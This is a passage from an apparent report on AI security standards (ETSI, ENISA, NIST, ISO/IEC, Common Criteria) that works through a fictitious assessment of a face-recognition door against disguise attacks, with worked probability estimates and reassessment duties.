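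The choice between "shall" and "should" matters most where information passes from the developer to the operator. If developers find a threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell system operators, who can include it in their own threat models. But developers are only advised to share their test findings. A supplier could meet the requirement by warning the office that disguises sometimes fool the matcher, without saying that they do so a quarter of the time. The office would know it needs a second check, but not how good that check has to be.

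A similar gap exists after an update. Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. An assessor who relies on robust accuracy measured last year cannot assume they did so unless the contract requires it.

The standard is not meant for academics who build and test AI systems purely for research and will not deploy them. The algorithm in such a system may be easy or hard to attack, but there is no application to protect. ETSI do not say why they leave these systems out, but the likely reason is that an attack on one would harm hardly anyone. The exclusion ends when somebody puts the system to use. If the office downloads a matcher from a university's website, it takes on the operator's duties of assessing the risks of an external component, justifying the use of a poorly documented one, and re-running the evaluations. An office with 200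 employees can hardly run the evaluations itself, so it will need to hire a tester or buy from somebody who has hired one.

ETSI also planned a companion document, TS 104 216, to guide assessors who check conformity with the standard. Shortly after the standard came out, techUK described the companion as still in development. The companion would have to specify what evidence shows that a system "withstands" an attack, because the standard leaves this to the assessor.

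### ENISA's report of 2021

*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, starts from the machine learning algorithm, which it calls the most essential element of an AI system. ENISA collected more than 200 documents, about half of them on security, and classified 40 commonly used algorithms by the kind of data they take and the way they learn. It then linked threats to vulnerabilities, and vulnerabilities to controls.

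The controls came from established security catalogues, including the international standard ISO 27001 and NIST's catalogue 800-53, and from the research literature. The catalogues were found to need additions designed for machine learning, which the literature supplied. One such addition, including adversarial examples in the training data, acts on the algorithm, and a laboratory can measure its effect on the resulting model. A rule about who may log in to the training server acts on the algorithm's surroundings.

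The agency did not publish only the new controls because measures specific to machine learning would give "only a partial picture" of the work needed, since applications also face ordinary threats. It added that nobody can assess the risks or set priorities among the controls without knowing the context, such as the data an application handles and how a company deploys it. The title names only the algorithm, but the study also covers the application. China's standard has the same mismatch between title and contents.

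ENISA acknowledged that the controls it had collected from research had not been validated in depth, that their application had not been standardised, and that some reduced performance. It wanted benchmarks of their effectiveness. Five years later, prEN 18282 still has to take into account that some techniques are not mature or available for every kind of system.

In a later publication, from 2023, ENISA addressed the same question from the organisation's perspective. A survey of national authorities found that they were poorly prepared to monitor and enforce cybersecurity requirements for AI. ENISA's main recommendation was that organisations add AI security to their existing security practices. Under this approach, the office would add poisoning and disguises to its existing security plan for locks and computers rather than write a separate plan for its matcher.

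### NIST and ISO/IEC

In the United States, NIST covers attacks on models and controls for systems in separate documents. The attack names used so far in this report come from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but its discussion of defences shows why a requirement on the model alone would be hard to write.

Widely used learning algorithms lack security arguments comparable to those behind modern ciphers, so developers judge most defences by experiment. New attacks often defeat these defences, and researchers measure defences in different ways. Making a model more robust may also make it less accurate or less fair to some groups of people. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that organisations may have to look beyond adversarial testing and decide, among other things, how much risk they can accept.

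NIST's control overlays start from the system. Federal agencies choose their security measures from the 800-53 catalogue, which has hundreds of controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those that suit a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper that proposed overlays for five situations:

- using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a large language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
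- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

Four of the five proposed situations describe a way of using AI, and the last is about developing it. The office's matcher would belong with predictive AI, and the assistant that issues day passes with single agents. Even if both contained models from the same supplier, the overlays could assign them very different controls, since a wrong answer from the matcher opens one door and a misled agent can call any tool it has. NIST used the concept paper to ask for comments on the proposed situations before writing the overlays.

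The international text closest to these is ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. It is for any organisation that develops or uses such systems, and covers the consequences of the threats throughout a system's life and ways to detect and reduce them. It gives guidance rather than requirements, so a company could follow it but could not be certified as conforming to it. In May 2026 prEN 18282 still cited it as a draft international standard.

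The European draft borrows its definition of model theft from this document, with a small addition. The term covers attackers who copy the model through repeated queries as well as those who copy it through direct access. A successful query attack shows something about how much the model's answers disclose, while a stolen file shows only that the server was poorly secured. A report should separate the two so that readers know whether to change the model or the server's security.

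### Reasons for treating the two together

| Text | Object of assessment | Demands on the model | Demands on the surroundings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI system | Protection against poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and flaws, where appropriate | Whatever the circumstances and risks require | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Security of the provider's infrastructure | In force and enforceable |
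| prEN 18282 | High-risk AI system | Measures and tests for five AI-specific problems | Circumstances, limits on damage; conventional security left to other standards | Draft; enquiry began in May 2026 |
| EN 304 223 | Models and systems meant for deployment | Testing, resistance to attack without a threshold | Permissions, logs, supply chain, recovery, users | Published December 2025 |
| ENISA's 2021 report | Algorithms and applications that use them | Controls from research | Established security controls | Report, not a standard |
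| NIST overlays | AI systems by type of use | Depends on the situation | Controls selected from 800-53 | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | AI systems | Guidance on AI-specific threats | Guidance throughout the life of the system | Draft international standard in May 2026 |

The reason these bodies state most plainly for examining a model's surroundings is that ordinary attacks also work on AI. ENISA added conventional controls to its list because of this, and CEN-CENELEC refers the provider to conventional standards. The reason holds whatever the state of research on models, because even a matcher that nobody could fool would not secure a door whose lock opens when someone cuts the power.

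The Joint Research Centre and NIST both rely on a different kind of reason, the weakness of known defences. This reason might lose force if researchers found a learning algorithm with strong and practical guarantees. ENISA and prEN 18282 both make the case for looking at context, and that case would remain, because a guarantee covers a class of attacks and somebody has to check whether the attacks a particular application faces belong to that class.

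The Commission's concern about circumvention is of a third kind because it is about providers rather than attackers. The draft guidelines apply it only to classification. It could extend to security testing, since a provider that could choose what is assessed would be tempted to submit the component with the best results, but this is an inference that the guidelines do not make.

The ETSI standard's stated aim is to give everyone in the supply chain a clear baseline, but it also does not explain why its scope covers models and systems together. Its provision on unresolved threats suggests that this is because developers and operators each need information that only the other can supply. Developers know the model's weaknesses, while operators know what the system can do and who might attack it.

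We also infer that Article 55 addresses models directly because their makers cannot foresee every use. A high-risk system, by contrast, has an intended purpose that an assessor can judge it against.

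## A joint assessment worked through

The office, its door and every test result in this assessment are fictitious. The only real figures are those attributed to a named document. The assessor prepares, plans, tests, concludes and reports, which is the usual order and the one China's standard also follows.

### The door, the limit and the attacker

The assessment covers the front entrance on weekdays between eight and six, while a guard sits at the desk. The system assessed consists of version 4.2 of the face matcher with its threshold τ, the camera and lamp, the 200 templates, the lock, the guard and a liveness check, which is a second program that examines the same pictures for signs of a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. The office has also tightened the lockout, so after three failed tries the reader stays locked until the guard walks over and resets it. The server room is a separate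 deployment and needs its own assessment.

The policy allows only employees and admitted visitors to enter. No door enforces this perfectly, so before testing begins, the office sets a limit that at most one in ten people who come disguised as an employee may get past the reader during a visit. It can accept such a loose limit because the lobby contains little worth stealing.

The attacker in the threat model has photographs of the employees and a few thousand dollars for masks, make-up and printed glasses. She knows about the liveness check and the lockout but has no access to the software or the matcher's parameters. The calculation excludes people who slip in behind an employee, steal the administrator's password or bribe the supplier's engineer. The assessor lists these attacks in the report so that nobody thinks the final figure covers them.

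### Two separate tests

A laboratory tests the matcher with the liveness check switched off. The testers adapt their disguises to the matcher and make 300 attempts, of which 6 succeed, a rate of 2 per cent with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 4.3 per cent. If the true rate were 4.3 per cent, a test of this size would produce six or fewer successes only one time in forty. If it were 0.74 per cent, six or more successes would be equally rare. This is a finding about the algorithm, because another laboratory could repeat the test at the same τ without knowing anything about the office.

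The finding on the application concerns the rest of the door. The installer tries 100 other disguises on the liveness check, which misses 10 of them, and triggers the lockout 20 times, which works every time. If attempts and checks are independent, the chance of getting in within k tries is

chance of entry = 1 − (1 − q × b)ᵏ

where q is the chance of fooling the matcher and b the chance of then getting past the liveness check. For three tries this gives 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)³, or about 0.6 per cent. With 500 tries it would be about 63 per cent, so the lockout contributes a great deal to the result. The table also shows what happens at either end of the matcher's interval.

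| Situation | q = 0.74% | q = 2% | q = 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tries, independent checks (b = 10%) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 500 tries, independent checks (b = 10%) | 31% | 63% | 88% |
| 3 tries, dependent checks (b = 80%) | 1.8% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The liveness check's rate is uncertain too, with an interval from 4.9 to 17.6 per cent. Even if both rates are at the top of their intervals, the chance of entry in three tries is 2.3 per cent. Given the results of the two separate tests, an assessor might readily approve the door.

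### Disguises that fool both checks

The installer measured how often the liveness check misses disguises in general, but the formula requires how often the liveness check misses disguises that have already fooled the matcher. Those are probably the best disguises. A silicone mask that closely matches an employee's face may also pass the liveness check, while a creased photograph fools neither program.

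If the liveness check misses 80 per cent of the disguises that fool the matcher, the chance of entry in three tries rises to 4.7 per cent, about eight times the first estimate. Both separate tests can still be correct, because the check would miss 10 per cent of all disguises if it missed 80 per cent of the few that fool the matcher and 8.6 per cent of the others.

Without information about this dependence, the assessor can only assume the worst, that the liveness check stops none of the attackers who would fool the matcher. The chance of entry is then 5.9 per cent, or 12 per cent at the top of the matcher's interval, which is over the office's limit.

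Neither test could have revealed the dependence, because one had no liveness check and the other had no matcher. To measure it, a tester has to present the same disguises to both programs, through the same camera and in the same light, which amounts to assembling the system. The laboratory's six successful disguises are too few for this measurement. If five of the six also got past the liveness check, the interval for b would run from 36 to over 99 per cent.

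The assessor therefore suspends the lockout for one weekend and has testers make 1,000 attempts at the complete door. Twenty attempts fool the matcher, and 16 of these also pass the liveness check and open the lock. The rate of entry is 1.6 per cent per try, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.6 per cent. Over three tries that becomes 4.7 per cent, with an interval from 2.7 to 7.6 per cent, which is within the limit.

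A designer can sometimes predict such dependence. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that attacks carry over more easily between models derived from the same parent model. If the matcher and the liveness check both started from one freely available network, a disguise developed to fool one is more likely to fool the other. The NCSC suggests using different architectures or training data, and adding controls that don't use machine learning. But a designer who follows this advice still doesn't know the value of b.

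Standards for biometric products already define measures for the complete system. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies log-in technology, defines an attack's acceptance rate in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) as the share of impostor attempts that the full system accepts. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend that this rate be below 7 per cent. The office's door easily achieves that, but the figure would be a poor target for it. At 7 per cent per try, an attacker would get in 20 per cent of the time with three independent tries and 52 per cent of the time with ten. NIST also wrote the guidelines for logging in to online services, and they allow biometrics only together with a physical device that the user holds, whereas the office's door requires only a face.

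### Why a second try differs from the first

The formula treats every try as independent, which is rarely realistic. Suppose that 1.6 per cent of disguises open the door every time and the rest never do. An attacker who brings one disguise then has a 1.6 per cent chance of getting in, whether she tries three times or 500 times, so the formula overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. For example, she might notice that the reader takes longer to reject her when she tilts her head, and use that to improve her next try.

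The testers' attempts are not independent either. If they used ten kinds of disguise a hundred times each, and all 16 entries came from one kind, the average would still be 1.6 per cent. But an attacker who chose that kind would have a 16 per cent chance of getting in on each try and a 41 per cent chance within three tries. The FIDO Alliance avoids this average by calculating the rate separately for each kind of attack object.

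In the office's test, most kinds of attack produced some entries. Silicone masks succeeded most often, with 3 entries in 100 attempts, which gives an 8.7 per cent chance of entry within three tries. That is just within the limit, but the estimate is uncertain after only 100 attempts, and the true three-try figure for masks could be as high as 23 per cent.

The same difficulty affects employees. NIST recommends that a biometric system wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of genuine users. If rejections at the office's door were independent and happened 5 per cent of the time, three in a row would occur once in 8,000 entries, or about once in 40 working days for 200 employees. In practice, an employee with a bandaged nose will probably fail all three attempts every morning until it heals.

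### The verdict

The assessor can now write the joint verdict, with separate findings followed by one conclusion and its conditions.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding on the algorithm | Version 4.2 of the matcher, at the installed threshold, accepted 6 of 300 disguises (2%, interval 0.74–4.3%). The testers had photographs of employees and adapted their disguises, but did not have the model's parameters. |
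| Finding on the application | The liveness check missed 10 of 100 disguises. The lockout worked in 20 of 20 trials. At the complete door, 20 of 1,000 disguises fooled the matcher, and 16 of those opened the lock. |
| Conclusion | The entrance meets the office's limit of 10% for the mixture of disguises tested. The estimated chance of entry in one visit is 4.7% (interval 2.7–7.6%), assuming independent tries. The tests do not settle whether the entrance meets the limit for silicone masks alone. |
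| Conditions of use | A guard is present and only the guard can reset the lockout. The liveness check is on. The matcher, threshold, camera and lamp are unchanged. There are at most 250 templates, and the office deletes those of departing staff the same day. The verdict expires after one year. |

The verdict depends heavily on the guard, because an attacker with a 1.6 per cent chance per try would almost certainly get in within 500 independent tries. It also depends on how quickly the personnel department reports departures. If a report takes a week, the verdict doesn't apply during that week.

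If the assessor had stopped after the two separate tests, passing the door would have been wrong and failing it would have been premature. For such cases, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) lets evaluators give a third verdict, "inconclusive".

### Assumptions that nobody tests

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, provides a well-established model for conditions of use. An evaluation starts from a document called the security target, which describes the threats to the product, the rules that apply where it is used, and assumptions about its surroundings. An assumption might be that the administrator's console is in a restricted area, or that users do not write down their passwords.

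Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. The standard permits assumptions only about the product's surroundings, not its behaviour, because the evaluation is meant to check that behaviour. Evaluators may object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but they don't visit the customer to check whether assumptions hold.

Suppose the supplier has the reader, the matcher and the liveness check evaluated as one product. The security target would then list the guard as an assumption, and the product could pass even if half its buyers had no guard. The Common Criteria therefore advise a buyer to check that the security problem described in the security target matches their own, that the operating environment meets the stated conditions, and that staff follow the developer's instructions. If any of these is untrue, the buyer cannot rely on the result. In the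 office's joint assessment, the guard is part of what is assessed, so the assessor has to see him reset the lock.

Under the standard, if evaluators cannot get the evidence they need about another company's component, that component counts as part of the product's surroundings, and the security target states that the component must work as intended. A door manufacturer whose supplier refuses to provide evidence about the matcher could therefore obtain a certificate that covers everything except the matcher, and a buyer would have to read the security target to notice.

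### Building on an earlier certificate

The Common Criteria also describe composite evaluation, a method for reusing an earlier evaluation. It comes from the smart card industry, where a manufacturer has a chip evaluated once and several companies then write software for it and sell the result as payment or signature cards. The evaluator of a finished card reuses the chip's results, evaluates the software, and checks whether the software uses the chip as the chip's instructions require. The evaluator must also look for vulnerabilities in the whole card and test it, even if the chip and the software are both already certified, because two secure parts can be vulnerable when combined.

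For this purpose the chip's evaluator writes a report on the attacks considered and their results. It gives enough detail for the card's evaluator to repeat the attacks that call for extra protection in the software. Under the rules of the Joint Interpretation Library, the report goes to the card's evaluator and certification body, but not to the company that writes the software. The office and its supplier could make a similar arrangement. A supplier that doesn't want customers to know which masks fool its matcher could tell the office's assessor in confidence.

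The method suits a face matcher only if the office uses it as delivered, because the lower layer, here the matcher, must be independent of the upper layer, which must not modify it. The method therefore does not apply if the door retrains the matcher on the pictures it takes. The Common Criteria describe two other ways of combining components, in which the parts rely on each other over a connection or are combined without separation, but offer no specific evaluation technique for either. An agent that repeatedly calls tools and reads their answers seems closer to these two arrangements than to a smart card.

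Earlier results also become outdated, so the Joint Interpretation Library allows evaluators to reuse the special report for at most 18 months. If several layers build on one another, the oldest report determines the deadline. A certification body may demand a reassessment sooner if attack methods have changed substantially. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2025) serves the same harmonising purpose for certification in the EU.

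### The same matcher at a shop door

Suppose a grocer buys version 4.2 of the matcher for a small shop that stays open at night without staff. The door opens when the matcher recognizes the face of one of the shop's 5,000 registered customers. The grocer wants to rely on the office's assessment.

Against a list of 200 people, the same matcher at the same threshold would still accept about 2 per cent of those disguises, as the laboratory found. But the shop's list is 25 times as long, so an attacker has more faces to choose from and the door compares his face with more templates. NIST require that comparisons of two different people match no more than once in 10,000 times. If a door's matcher only just met this requirement and the comparisons were independent, a stranger who made no attempt to impersonate anyone would match somebody 2 per cent of the time on a list of 200, and 39 per cent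 of the time on a list of 5,000.

The grocer will therefore probably have to raise τ, and the figure of 6 in 300 does not apply to the new threshold. If the laboratory kept the pictures, it can compare them with a longer list of templates and count again at the higher threshold, without repeating every attempt.

Much less of the finding on the application still holds. Nobody is there at three in the morning to reset the lock, so it has to reset itself. If it does so after ten minutes, an attacker can make 500 tries in about 28 hours, spread over a few nights. The liveness check now works in the light of street lamps and passing headlights, and the installer has to test it again in that light. The rate of 1.6 per cent was measured with the office's camera, lamp and threshold, so the grocer needs a new test of the complete door.

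An unattended reader also permits an attack that the office could reasonably ignore. Somebody with enough time can open the casing and feed a recorded or artificial picture directly to the computer, so that no disguise appears in front of the camera. The thousand attempts at the office provide no evidence about such injection attacks. NIST recommends checking the integrity of the sensor, which makes them easier to detect. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added the detection of injection attacks to its criteria.

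The security policy also differs. The shop admits anyone who has registered, so a thief may find it easier to register under a false name than to wear a mask. The grocer might decide that a few stolen sandwiches cost less than a better door. Otherwise, the grocer could require the customer's phone as well as a face, which would add a check that does not depend on the camera.

### Who has to reassess what

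ETSI relates its roles to those in the EU's AI Act. A developer can be a provider under the Act, and a system operator can be a deployer, or also a provider if it changes the system. In the office door example, the supplier is the provider and the office is the deployer. The table divides the work after a change in the way that seems most practical, but a contract or law may divide it differently.

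| Change | What to repeat | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the matcher or changes how it crops pictures | Matcher test, then test of the complete door | Provider for the first, deployer for the second |
| Somebody develops a better disguise | Matcher test with the new disguise | Provider; the deployer decides whether to keep using the door |
| The office fine-tunes the matcher on its own staff | Both tests | Deployer, now also acting as a provider |
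| The office changes the threshold | Recount of the stored attempts, then test of the complete door | Deployer |
| The office allows more tries or an automatic reset | Lockout trials and the calculation | Deployer |
| The office replaces the camera, the lamp or the liveness check | Test of the complete door | Deployer, using the new part's own test results |
| The number of employees grows well beyond 200 | Recount against the longer list of templates | Deployer |
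| The guard leaves at four instead of six | New threat model and verdict for the unattended hours | Deployer |

Most of the changes fall to the deployer, although the provider usually knows more about testing. ETSI addresses this by requiring operators to test a system, with the developer's support, before deploying it. It also requires a new threat review whenever somebody introduces or updates a setting, which would cover the threshold and the lockout. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers let operators try a new version of the model in advance, so the office's contract should require the supplier to announce every new version and keep the old one available until the tests are complete.

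Smart card certification splits the work in a similar way. When a chip changes, the chip's certification body assesses the new chip, and the card's certification body then uses that assessment to decide about the card.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one control twice. If the laboratory had left the liveness check on when it measured 2 per cent, that figure would already include the check's effect, and multiplying it by 10 per cent again would make the door look ten times as secure as it is. The same happens if an assessor takes a full-system acceptance rate from a certificate of the kind the FIDO Alliance issues and treats it as the matcher's. An assessor can also count a guard twice. If the guard has to leave the desk to reset the reader, he cannot stop somebody who slips in behind an employee while he is doing so.

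The rate of accidental matches also does not measure how often a disguise would succeed, so that needs a separate test. This limitation is one reason NIST restricts the use of biometrics.

Even 300 attempts without an entry would not rule out a success rate of 1 per cent, because at that rate all 300 would fail about one time in twenty. An office that sees the result before choosing its limit will be tempted to choose a limit that its door already meets.
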